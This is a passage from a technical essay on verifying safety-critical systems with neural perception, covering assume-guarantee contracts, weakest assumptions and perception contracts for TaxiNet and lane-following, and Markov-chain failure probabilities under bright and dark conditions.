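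Checking refinement can be easy or very hard, depending on the formulas in the contracts. Sharf and colleagues use only linear inequalities, so a computer can check refinement by solving two linear optimisation problems. Vin and colleagues allow much richer contracts, for which no algorithm can decide refinement in every case. Their tool tries an automatic method first, and if that fails, the user must supply a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In their braking example, the step from the component contracts to the system's safe distance needed a Lean proof because it involved nonlinear arithmetic with rounding.

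### When each part relies on the other

In the braking example, the brakes depend on the sensor and the sensor depends on the weather, but in a feedback loop two components can depend on each other. TaxiNet's network should work best on views like those in its training images, so a plausible contract for it is that its estimates are accurate as long as the aeroplane is within 8 metres of the centreline. A plausible contract for the steering is that it keeps the aeroplane within 8 metres as long as the estimates are accurate. Each contract assumes what the other guarantees, so the two contracts alone don't prove that both guarantees always hold.

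This doesn't follow. If the aeroplane is 20 metres from the line, on the grass, and the estimates are nonsense, then both assumptions are false. Both contracts are therefore satisfied, but both guarantees are false as well. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives a simpler counterexample, in which two components may do anything and both have the same property P as their assumption and their guarantee. Each component satisfies "if P, then P", but together they can still violate P.

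The composition formula avoids this mistake. If D stands for "within 8 metres" and E for "accurate estimates", the composed assumption is D ∨ E, so someone must still establish at least one of them by other means.

The standard way to do so uses time. Suppose we can show three things:

1. The aeroplane is within the limit at step 0.
2. If it is within the limit at step *k*, the estimate at step *k* is accurate.
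3. If it is within the limit and the estimate is accurate at step *k*, it is within the limit at step *k* + 1.

The first two facts imply that the estimate at step 0 is accurate. The third then implies that the aeroplane is within the limit at step 1, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. This proof by induction isn't circular, because each claim depends only on claims about the same or an earlier step, back to step 0. The aeroplane on the grass is no longer a counterexample, because it violates the first condition.

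The third condition, as stated, is false for the real aeroplane. An aeroplane that is 7.9 metres from the line and pointing away from it may cross the limit before any steering command takes effect, however accurate the estimate is. The proof needs an invariant that combines offset and heading, so that an aeroplane near the edge counts as "within the limit" only if it isn't heading outwards. Finding such an invariant is often the hardest part of the work, and the assume-guarantee rule doesn't help find one.

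*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) builds the time delay into the contract. Abadi and Lamport had previously written contracts as an implication, "the assumption implies the guarantee", but found that this permits behaviour it shouldn't. Suppose a car hits an obstacle after 3 seconds and its sensor develops a fault after 8. The assumption "the sensor is always accurate" is false for the run as a whole, so the run satisfies the contract despite the crash. The revised contract requires the guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption. The crash then violates the contract, because the sensor was still working at the time.

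The same change makes circular reasoning valid. If each component must keep its guarantee for one step longer than the other has kept its own, both guarantees hold at the first step, because neither could have failed earlier. Both therefore hold at the second step, and so on.

The delay has to exist in the machine as well as in the formula. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* examines pairs of components of the same kind and finds that they avoid circular dependence only if both their outputs and their contracts depend only on earlier inputs. The aeroplane has a physical delay, since steering now affects its position later, but two software modules that read each other's output from the same cycle have no delay.

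Computers can carry out some of these inductions automatically. Sharf and colleagues consider a car that must stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. Their method checks that the gap is large enough at the start, and that a sufficient gap at one step implies a sufficient gap at the next. Each check is a linear optimisation problem. The second shows that from then on the car always has at least 0.2 metres more than it needs. But the model makes the problem easier by assuming that the following car has exact measurements of the other's position and speed, and by setting no limit on how hard it can brake.

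Induction over steps works for safety properties because every violation happens at a particular step, so there is always a first violation to rule out. It doesn't work for guarantees that something will *eventually* happen. For example, two cars at a junction may each be guaranteed to go eventually if the other does. Both guarantees hold even if both cars wait forever, so there is no first violation to rule out.

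Circular reasoning is mainly a convenience. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) shows that any circular proof of the kind it studies can be converted into a non-circular one and vice versa. But in *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues warn hardware designers that commercial verification tools can give unsound results when properties depend on each other in a circle. An engineer who sees that two properties have passed has no obvious reason to suspect that each result relies on the other.

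### Whether splitting saves any work

All these rules are sound, but that doesn't mean they make verification easier. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solutions. Success depended critically on building suitable abstractions, which are simpler models that stand in for the neighbouring components. Justifying these abstractions required further abstractions, so they had to repeat the process many times.

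*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, is the most thorough test of whether splitting a system makes it easier to verify. Algorithms that learn assumptions automatically made it possible to compare splitting with whole-system checking on a large scale. For each finite-state system in a set, the researchers tried every way of dividing it in two, using two verification tools. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of a repeated task. Splitting let them verify larger systems than whole-system checking did in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger. The researchers call the results discouraging.

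Choosing better places to split a system in two would save the time spent on bad splits, but it couldn't beat the best result in the study, which tried all the two-way splits. Any improvement on that result has to come from somewhere else, such as more than two parts, simpler assumptions or different kinds of systems.

Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, who cite an early version of the study, changed several of these things at once. Their tool draws a network that links each variable to the variables that depend on it. It then divides the variables into groups of similar size while cutting as few links as possible, so that few signals pass between the parts. They compared the tool with NuSMV, a standard program that checks the whole system, with a limit of two hours. These are five of their 14 examples:

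| Example | Variables | States in each assumption | Time when split | Time for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple4 | 94 | 2 | 0.7 seconds | Not finished |
| guidance2 | 122 | 2 | 6.6 seconds | Not finished |
| robot1 | 92 | 2 or 3 | 283 seconds | 654 seconds |
| syncarb4 | 21 | 131 | 332 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| barrel2 | 60 | Unknown | Not finished | 4,886 seconds |

Splitting the system was faster in 10 of the 14 examples, including four that NuSMV couldn't finish. It was thousands of times slower in two and didn't finish in the other two. Nam and Alur blame large assumptions for the failures. In syncarb4, each assumption had 131 states, so the checker had to do a lot of work just to describe what one part needed from the other.

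The score of ten out of 14 somewhat overstates how well the researchers' tool performed. Four of the wins are artificial examples that they knew had small assumptions. The comparison also leaves out two examples on which the tool timed out in an earlier experiment.

Using more parts also made verification much faster in some cases and much slower in others. Simple4 took 1,526 seconds with two parts but 0.7 seconds with four, while robot1 took 283 seconds with two parts and didn't finish with three or four. Nam and Alur found no general rule for choosing the number of parts.

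More recent results are also mixed. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) give each component its own contract and look for a separate invariant for each, instead of one for the whole system. They tested this on two protocols that keep databases consistent. For the first, a standard method of committing transactions, an automatic tool took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the whole system. Finding invariants for the three parts took 30.4 seconds in parallel, but 52 seconds one after another. The proofs were about equally long, with 107 steps for the whole system and 102 for the parts combined.

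The gain was much clearer for the second protocol, which MongoDB uses in its database. The automatic tool failed on the whole system and on two of its three parts, so Dardik and Kang had to find those invariants by hand. But the proof for the whole took 1,686 steps, while the proofs for the three parts took 61, 123 and 188, or 372 in total. Dardik and Kang suggest that the contracts explain some of the difference. When proving the part that manages the log, they could assume that the servers elect at most one leader per term, a key fact they would otherwise have had to prove.

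In both cases, the researchers chose the splits and wrote the contracts by hand. They call automating the contracts a significant research problem in its own right. Henzinger and colleagues had identified much the same bottleneck 27 years earlier.

### Why neural components change the comparison

These experiments all compared splitting with a method that checks the whole system exactly and often works. No such method exists for an aeroplane that steers by camera, because nobody can write down the set of images its camera might produce. There, splitting only has to improve on whole-system testing, which engineers must repeat whenever the system changes. Vin and colleagues point out that with contracts, engineers only have to recheck the parts that changed.

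The assumptions may also be simpler. The 131-state assumptions in syncarb4 had to describe which sequences of signals one part could send another, whereas "the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the truth" is a single inequality. In TaxiNet, the network's output is an obvious place to divide the system. The network receives 216,000 numbers and passes on only two, so a contract at its output is far easier to write than one at its input. This advantage depends on the design, since a single network that turned images directly into steering commands would have no such place.

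A contract can cover a system with a neural component about which nothing is known. Vin and colleagues' car has three distance sensors: a radar that is reliable if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, a laser that is reliable without rain or snow, and a neural camera system with no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three estimates. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.5 metres of the truth, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about the neural network when the radar's and laser's conditions hold.

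Coding agents may also reduce the manual work. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for their braking car by hand, which took significant time. For a drone example of similar complexity, the coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. The verification tool generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts, and Lean checks the proofs, so engineers don't have to trust the agent's reasoning, though they still have to write the right contracts.

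A neural network may be unable to satisfy the contract that the system needs. TaxiNet's average error in offset was about 1.2 metres in one set of tests, so it would violate a contract that limited the error to 0.5 metres. Engineers can loosen the bound until the network meets it, but the controller may then be unable to keep the aeroplane on the taxiway. Researchers have responded by computing automatically how much error the rest of the system can tolerate, and by writing contracts that must hold only with a stated probability.

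## Working out what the perception network must deliver

An engineer who guesses what to assume about TaxiNet's estimates may choose a bound so tight that it rejects safe networks. Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) compute the assumption instead. They model the controller and the aircraft but not the camera or the network, and they let the network's outputs take any value. An algorithm then works out which sequences of outputs keep the aircraft safe.

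The result is the *weakest assumption*. Let M be the controller and aircraft together, P the safety property and A the weakest assumption. Then for every possible perception component N:

M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A

The "if" direction makes A usable in the basic assume-guarantee rule. The "only if" direction means that A excludes no harmless behaviour. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that this assumption makes the rule's premises necessary as well as sufficient. An assumption written by hand, such as "the error is at most 0.5 metres", usually lacks the "only if" direction, so a network can violate it and still be safe.

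### A taxiway with three positions

Suppose an aeroplane can be at the left, centre or right of a taxiway, and at each step the network reports one of these positions. If the report is "left", the controller moves the aeroplane one position to the right. If it is "right", the controller moves it one position to the left, and if it is "centre", the aeroplane goes straight on. The next position depends on the true position and the report:

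| True position | Report "left" | Report "centre" | Report "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centre | Left | Grass |
| Centre | Right | Centre | Left |
| Right | Grass | Right | Centre |

If the aeroplane starts at the centre, two "left" reports in a row put it on the grass, which is the error state, but "left" followed by "right" brings it back to the centre. The weakest assumption that keeps it off the grass is that the number of "left" reports so far never differs from the number of "right" reports by more than one. "Centre" reports don't matter. This assumption mentions only the network's outputs, so a program can check it without access to the aeroplane's position.

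Now suppose the aeroplane may start at either the left or the centre. The algorithm has to keep track of every position that is consistent with the reports so far:

- From {left, centre}, a "left" report leads to {centre, right}, and a "centre" report changes nothing. A "right" report leads to {grass, left}. This set contains the error state, so the algorithm forbids the report.
- From {centre, right}, a "right" report leads back to {left, centre}, and a "centre" report again changes nothing. The algorithm forbids "left".

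The new assumption has only two safe states and requires "left" and "right" reports to alternate, beginning with "left". It is stricter than the previous assumption because an initial "right" report would do no harm if the aeroplane were really at the centre. The network is therefore allowed fewer errors when the aeroplane's position is uncertain.

### The algorithm and its results on TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that their model is safe when every estimate is correct, which exposes any faults in the controller itself. The algorithm then has six steps:

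1. Combine the model of the controller and aircraft with an error state that records any violation of the safety property.
2. Hide every event that the assumption may not mention, such as steering commands.
3. Move errors back to their cause. If an estimate leads to an error with no further estimate in between, treat that estimate as the error.
4. Make the model deterministic by grouping states that the visible events can't tell apart, as in the example. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat a whole group as an error if any state in it is one.
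5. Add a "sink" state for sequences that the model can never produce, and place no restrictions on them.
6. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

This leaves a finite automaton whose paths are exactly the permitted sequences. The algorithm has no separate step to merge equivalent states. The smallest TaxiNet model has none to merge, since each of the automaton's seven states permits a different set of continuations.

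That model divides the offset into three bands, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centreline, and the heading into three bands, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees either way. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried finer divisions of the offset, on a MacBook Air:

| Offset bands | States in controller and aircraft model | States in assumption | Time |
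|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

These assumptions are small and mention only the network's estimates. With *b* offset bands and three heading bands, there are 3*b* combinations, but the aeroplane can't reach two of them. It points right only after moving right, so it can't point right while in the leftmost band. For the same reason, it can't point left while in the rightmost band. That leaves 3*b* − 2 combinations, which is the number of states in every row.

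The automaton thus has one state for each situation the aeroplane can be in. This is possible because the model's aeroplane always starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and responds to each command in exactly one way. The estimates therefore determine the commands, and the commands determine the aeroplane's position. A real aeroplane also responds to wind, slopes and worn tyres, so the automaton's state would no longer match the aeroplane's situation.

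Because of the same idealisation, a network that ignores its camera and always reports "on the line, pointing straight ahead" satisfies the assumption, since the model's aeroplane then rolls straight on for ever. To rule out such a network, the engineers would have to add disturbances to the aircraft model. This would make the assumption stricter, as the uncertain starting position did. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the assumption can become empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates guarantees safety.

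If the assumption can also depend on the aeroplane's true position, the algorithm yields a separate requirement for each true state. Suppose the aeroplane is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centreline and points more than 11.7 degrees further right. Only a left turn can keep it on the taxiway. Three of the nine possible combinations of estimates make the controller turn left, and the network must output one of those. One of the three places the aeroplane near the centreline, but this large error is harmless because the estimated heading still triggers the turn. When the aeroplane is on the centreline and pointing straight, all nine combinations are acceptable, since no single command can take it off the taxiway.

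### Learning the assumption from queries

Păsăreanu had earlier worked with other colleagues on a different method, for ordinary software. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes how the method uses L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton through queries, to find an assumption about a component M2 under which another component M1 is safe.

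L* asks questions of two kinds. A *membership query* concerns one sequence of events, and a model checker answers it by running M1 on that sequence. In the taxiway example with a known start, "left, left" would get the answer no and "left, right" the answer yes. Once L* has enough answers to build a consistent automaton, it proposes that automaton as the assumption. The model checker then tests the proposal in two stages:

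- It checks whether M1 is safe under the proposed assumption. If not, the assumption permits a dangerous sequence, and L* uses that sequence to tighten it.
- If M1 is safe, it checks whether M2 satisfies the assumption. If so, the proof is complete. If not, M2 can produce a sequence that the assumption forbids, and the model checker runs M1 on it. If M1 fails, the system has a real fault. Otherwise the assumption was too strict, and L* loosens it.

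In one of the paper's examples, the input component of a communication channel passes data to an output component and waits for an acknowledgement. The property to verify is that inputs and outputs alternate. The first assumption L* generated allowed an acknowledgement before any output, so a second input could arrive too early. The second assumption ruled this out, which completed the proof. The researchers then replaced the output component with one that could accept several messages before producing an output. The second assumption was now too strict, and L* needed two more rounds to reach the weakest assumption.

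L* can therefore stop early, with an assumption that is stricter than necessary but good enough for the particular M2. The direct algorithm always computes the weakest assumption in full. Its grouping step can also produce exponentially many states, whereas L* never proposes an automaton larger than the smallest one for the weakest assumption. If that smallest automaton has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals.

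But L* needs a model of M2. In TaxiNet, M2 is the camera and the network, and no one can check whether they satisfy a proposed assumption for every possible image. The direct algorithm needs only M1, so it suits systems with neural perception. It can compute the whole requirement before anyone has trained a network, though it doesn't settle whether the camera and network satisfy that requirement.

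### Perception contracts

A weakest assumption takes no account of what real networks get wrong. Researchers at the University of Illinois start from a particular network's errors and look for a requirement that covers them and still keeps the system safe. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, call such a requirement a *perception contract*. It gives, for each true state *x*, a set M(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, state the two conditions it has to meet:

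- *Conformance*: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(*x*).
- *Correctness*: if the controller acts on any estimates from these sets, the system stays safe.

The conditions pull in opposite directions. A larger M(*x*) makes conformance easier and correctness harder.

Astorga and colleagues construct contracts by alternating between learning from data and checking with a solver. They run the network on images whose true state is known and keep the estimates that lead to a safe next step. A learning program builds a decision tree that accepts all of them. The solver then searches for a pair of true state and estimate that the tree accepts but that would take the system outside its invariant. Any pair it finds becomes an example to reject, and the learning program builds a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds no such pair, at which point the contract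 is correct.

Their main case study is a small electric vehicle in simulation, which follows a lane 4 metres wide using a neural lane detector called LaneNet. Let *d* be its offset from the lane's centre in metres and *ψ* its heading error in radians. The invariant concerns the quantity

V = √(*d*² + *ψ*²)

which must not grow from one step to the next. The vehicle starts within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction, so V is at most 1.23. If V never grows, the offset never exceeds 1.23 metres, well inside the 2-metre limit.

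This invariant was too strict. If the vehicle is a centimetre right of the centre and the network estimates that it is a centimetre left, the vehicle steers right and V grows. Astorga and colleagues therefore allowed V to vary freely below 1. The vehicle still can't leave the lane, but the network no longer has to be perfect near the centre.

They divided the possible offsets and headings into 40 regions and collected 24,144 images. With the relaxed invariant and speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, their tool found contracts for all 40 regions when it could use the true state and the estimate as separate variables. In 30 regions, every training image led to a safe step, and finding a contract took 321 seconds on average. In the other ten, some images led to unsafe steps, so the contract had to accept only the safe ones, and finding it took 872 seconds on average.

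One contract covers a vehicle that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points back towards it. If the offset and heading errors add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees. The contract sets no limit in the other direction, because such errors only make the vehicle steer harder towards the centre. A limit of 7.6 degrees in both directions would reject these harmless errors.

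An earlier paper from the group, Hsieh, Li and colleagues' *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, describes the errors with simpler shapes derived from the safety requirement and the data. In Astorga and colleagues' comparison, deriving these shapes took 5 seconds per region, against more than 90 for perception contracts. But in the regions with some unsafe images, the shapes covered only 51% of the safe training examples on average, while the contracts covered all of them.

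The proof of correctness has a small gap. Because of rounding errors, the solver sometimes returned only counterexamples that the contract already excluded. In those cases, Astorga and colleagues treated the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

Conformance is a bigger problem, because nobody can prove it without a formula for what the camera sees. Astorga and colleagues tested it on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts correctly distinguished safe estimates from unsafe ones 99.9% of the time in the safer regions and 89% of the time in the others, which include the regions where the vehicle is closest to danger.

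Li, Yang and colleagues attach a statistical guarantee to conformance. If a fraction *p̂* of *n* random samples conforms, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true rate is at least

*p̂* − √(−ln *δ* / 2*n*)

It would take about 34,500 samples to be 99.9% confident that the true rate is at most one percentage point below the measured rate. Strictly, the formula applies only to a contract fixed before sampling. The algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a rigorous bound would need a fresh set.

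### Shrinking the conditions and correcting the estimates

Sometimes no contract is both conformant and correct, because the network is too inaccurate in some weather or light. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) address this in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* by narrowing the conditions under which they claim safety. Their system lands an aircraft by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from touchdown. The algorithm builds a contract from images taken across a range of conditions and tries to prove that the aircraft converges to within 3.6 metres of its planned path. If the proof fails, it removes some conditions and tries again.

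The researchers applied the method to simulated images with varying light and sun angle, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. In both cases it found a set of conditions under which the proof succeeded. The sets had irregular shapes, so an operator couldn't summarize them as a minimum light level and a maximum depth of snow. The result is still useful to an operator because it indicates when to use the system and how accurate the network must be.

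Another approach uses the contract while the vehicle is moving. The contract gives the acceptable estimates for each true state, but the vehicle has only an estimate, so it inverts the contract to find the true states that could have produced that estimate. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed a related inverse contract, which maps each estimate to its possible error so that the controller can allow for it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra choose the riskiest of the possible true states and make the controller act as if the vehicle were in that state.

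The tests used a simulated car that follows another vehicle, in 54 scenarios that combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With neural perception, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the time to finish by only 2.8% on average.

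In the 12 remaining failures, the true state lay outside the set that the inverted contract had produced. On test data, this set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, so the accuracy the network needs also depends on the rest of the system, as one would expect from the weakest assumption.

Miao and colleagues also prove that the corrected car is safe if the contract conforms, but the proof requires that any command safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a vehicle 10 metres ahead will also stop for one 20 metres ahead. It is false for steering if the car might be on either side of the lane, because a sharp right turn that saves a car at the left edge would take a car near the right edge off the road.

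### What to do with an assumption that the network violates

Neither method shows that a trained network meets its requirement, and TaxiNet does not meet its own. Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's measured error rates to compute the chance that the network would violate their assumption at some point in a run. For both a more accurate and a less accurate version, this chance approached 1 as the run grew longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. Any network with a fixed chance of a dangerous error should show the same pattern, since a long enough run will eventually include one.

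Even so, the requirement makes a better *test oracle* (a rule that decides whether an output passes) than accuracy does. When the aeroplane was far to the right and pointing further right, the network placed it in exactly the correct bands only about 31% of the time in the measured data, but its estimates led to the necessary left turn about 74% of the time. (Both figures treat errors in offset and heading as independent, as the paper's model does.) An accuracy test would count many harmless errors as failures and give the same weight to errors on the centreline, where any estimate is acceptable. A test based on the requirement isolates the 26% of cases that would endanger the aeroplane, so engineers can concentrate on collecting more images like those.

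Engineers can also use the version of the assumption that mentions only estimates to test a network on unlabelled video, because they don't need to measure where the aeroplane was. If the sequence of estimates violates the assumption, the network has failed. This works only as far as the aircraft model is accurate and the video starts from the position that the model assumes.

The same requirements could serve as training targets. Engineers could reward the network for any estimate that leads to a safe command, rather than only for the exact position, so that training focuses on the cases that matter for safety. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. They report that their industrial partner was already using the requirements to help decide what to demand of the network.

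An assumption can also be monitored during operation. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, a monitor aborts the run when the network produces an estimate that the assumption forbids, before the controller acts on it. The model never reached an error state with this monitor. The guarantee no longer depends on the network's accuracy, but it does depend on being able to stop safely. A taxiing aeroplane can usually brake to a stop, but one about to touch down can't. A violation is also almost certain in a long run, so an inaccurate network would make the aeroplane stop often.

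Perception contracts are harder to monitor in this way because checking one requires the true state. Astorga and colleagues suggest checking them on test tracks with extra position sensors, where each check takes about 0.003 seconds. These checks can reveal faults that watching the vehicle would miss. In one example, LaneNet detected only two lanes on a three-lane road, so the vehicle in the rightmost lane behaved as if it were in the left one. The error did not violate the invariant at low speed, but it would have at a higher speed. Because the contract has to hold at every permitted speed, the check flagged the estimate even when the vehicle was moving slowly.

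In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues derived the condition to monitor from the network's training data instead of from the system's needs. They recorded the range of values that neurons near the output took during training, then used a verifier to prove properties of the remaining layers, assuming the values stay in that range. A monitor warns if they don't. For an Audi network that chooses a car's next waypoint, they proved under this assumption that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight on.

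## Replacing perception with measured error probabilities and bounds

TaxiNet will almost certainly violate its requirement if a run lasts long enough, so nobody can prove that it never will. Engineers can still measure how often the network errs and by how much, then use those measurements in place of the camera and the network to calculate how the errors affect the aeroplane. The result is a probability of failure.

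### From a table of errors to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues start from a *confusion matrix*, a table that developers routinely use to evaluate classifiers. Each row is a true state, each column is an estimate, and each entry counts the test images with that combination. These are the counts for TaxiNet's heading estimates on 11,108 images, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline's direction:

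| True heading | Estimate "left" | Estimate "straight" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives a probability. The network recognises a straight heading with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675, and mistakes it for a left heading with probability 0.304. It recognises left headings much more reliably (0.957) than right ones (0.516), perhaps because of where the camera sits. A second table does the same for the offset, which the model divides into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide.

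Let α(*s*, *y*) be the measured probability of estimate *y* when the true state is *s*. With the controller again written as *g* and the dynamics as *f*, the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* in one step is

P(*s*, *s′*) = the sum of α(*s*, *y*) over all estimates *y* for which *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s′*

These probabilities define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state.

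For example, suppose the aeroplane is in the middle band and points straight ahead. The network places it in the middle band with probability 0.842, one band to the right with probability 0.148 and one band to the left with probability 0.01. It estimates the heading correctly with probability 0.675. The model treats errors in offset and heading as independent, so both estimates are correct with probability 0.842 × 0.675, or about 0.568. A few wrong combinations, such as "right of the line, pointing left", also make the controller go straight, which raises the total probability of going straight to 0.614. The controller unnecessarily turns right with probability 0.266 and left with probability 0.121.

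After the mistaken right turn, the aeroplane is one band to the right and points right. Another right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit, and by the same calculation, that turn has a probability of 0.037. The chance of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. The same path to the left adds almost nothing, because the network is much better at recognising left headings.

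A probabilistic model checker, a program that does this arithmetic for every path, took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of 30 steps. The number of weights in the network does not affect this time, because the chain contains only the bands and the measured probabilities. Engineers can also try a new controller without photographing the taxiway again, because the confusion matrix describes only the camera and the network.

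The probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. The 0.516 for right headings comes from 1,972 images, so its sampling error is about 0.02 either way. The zero in the table is a bigger problem. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero, but the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, ignoring transitions that never occurred in the data, but could not get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

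### Bright and dark taxiways

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in its data. When Watson and colleagues separated TaxiNet's images by brightness, they found that the network classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The kinds of error also differed. When the aeroplane was on the line and pointing straight, the network wrongly reported a left heading for 44 bright images and 621 dark ones, an error that makes the controller turn right, away from the line.

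Another frequent error in the dark does no harm. When the aeroplane was one band left of the line and pointed straight, the network's estimate was correct 125 times but was "on the line, pointing left" 765 times. Păsăreanu and colleagues' controller turns right for both estimates, which is the correct response.

Watson and colleagues therefore build one Markov chain for each lighting condition. They define a *scenario* as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20, and summarise it by a matrix A and a vector b:

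- A(*s*, *s′*) is the probability that an aeroplane that starts in state *s* is in state *s′* at the end and has not failed.
- b(*s*) is the probability that an aeroplane that starts in *s* has failed by the end.

Both come from multiplying the chain's one-step matrix by itself 20 times, with failure as a state that the aeroplane can never leave. If one scenario follows another, the summary of the pair is

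(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second part adds the probability that the aeroplane fails in the first scenario to the probability that it survives the first and then fails in the second, starting from the state it was in when the first ended. This calculation is exact, so splitting the run into scenarios introduces no error.

The starting state may be uncertain. If the vector *x* gives the probability of each starting state, the probability of failure is the product *x*·b. Watson and colleagues then search for the worst *x* that meets a stated condition, which is a linear optimisation problem. Their "nominal" condition requires a probability of at least 90% that the aeroplane starts in the middle band and points straight. A looser condition requires a probability of at least 90% that it starts within 4.8 metres of the line, whatever its heading. The highest failure probabilities over two scenarios,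 or 40 steps, are:

| Scenarios | Nominal start | Start within 4.8 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled, then pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 |

Most of the 3% in the first row comes from the 10% uncertainty about the start. An aeroplane that starts on the line and points straight fails with probability 0.9%. The optimisation places the remaining 10% in the worst starting state, at the far right and pointing further right, where the failure probability is 22.1%.

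The order of the scenarios matters for a similar reason. From that worst state, the aeroplane has an 82.9% probability of failing within 20 dark steps, so a bad start is much more dangerous in the dark. If the bright scenario comes first, the controller usually has time to bring the aeroplane back to the line before the dark scenario begins.

Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took 79.56 seconds on a laptop, and finding all the worst cases then took less than 0.2 seconds. By comparison, building one chain for the whole run and computing its failure probabilities directly took about 7 seconds for two bright scenarios, but 481.692 seconds for 64. Splitting is therefore faster for long runs or many different sequences, but slower for a single short one.

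Watson and colleagues also applied this approach to changes in the road rather than the light, using a simulated race car that senses the walls with a laser scanner. They made one summary each for left turns, right turns and straights. These are enough to analyse any track built from such segments, although they assume that the controller always has the correct segment type. From a nominal start, the worst-case failure probability was 0.069 for four right turns and 0.338 for four left turns, so a designer could conclude that the car may be fit for a clockwise loop but not an anticlockwise one.

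### Errors that come together

The "pooled" row in the table uses a single confusion matrix for bright and dark images together. This is equivalent to assuming that the light changes at random at every step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images in the data. On a real taxiway, if one image is dark, the next one almost certainly is too. The pooled result, 0.307, is therefore ten times the correct figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the correct figure for a dark one.

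Correlation between errors in successive frames can greatly change the risk without changing the confusion matrix. Suppose a network errs in 10% of frames and a car crashes only after five errors in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that five given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the errors instead come from rain that spoils every frame in one drive out of ten, the probability is one in ten.

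Correlation can also reduce the risk. If a single error is enough to cause a crash, independent errors cause a crash in 99.5% of 50-frame drives, whereas the rain causes one in only 10% of drives. An analyst therefore can't assume that treating errors as independent is cautious.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, identifies the same gap. Hazards depend on sequences of errors, but a perception component processes one frame at a time. In the paper's example, rain or snow makes a car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position in several frames, so the car gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left across its path. To close the gap, the paper proposes an explicit formula that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of the errors in single frames. The formula may differ between conditions.

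Watson and colleagues' scenarios account for correlation caused by light, but within a bright scenario the chain still draws each image independently. The aeroplane's own shadow, which misled TaxiNet in the simulator tests, stays in view for many frames. Engineers could add a scenario for shadows, but they would need shadowed images for every state, and they can only add scenarios for causes they know about. The 3% figure for a bright taxiway is therefore credible only if the remaining errors are close to independent, which seems doubtful because the camera photographs nearly the same stretch of tarmac at each step.

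### Bounding a run of unknown length

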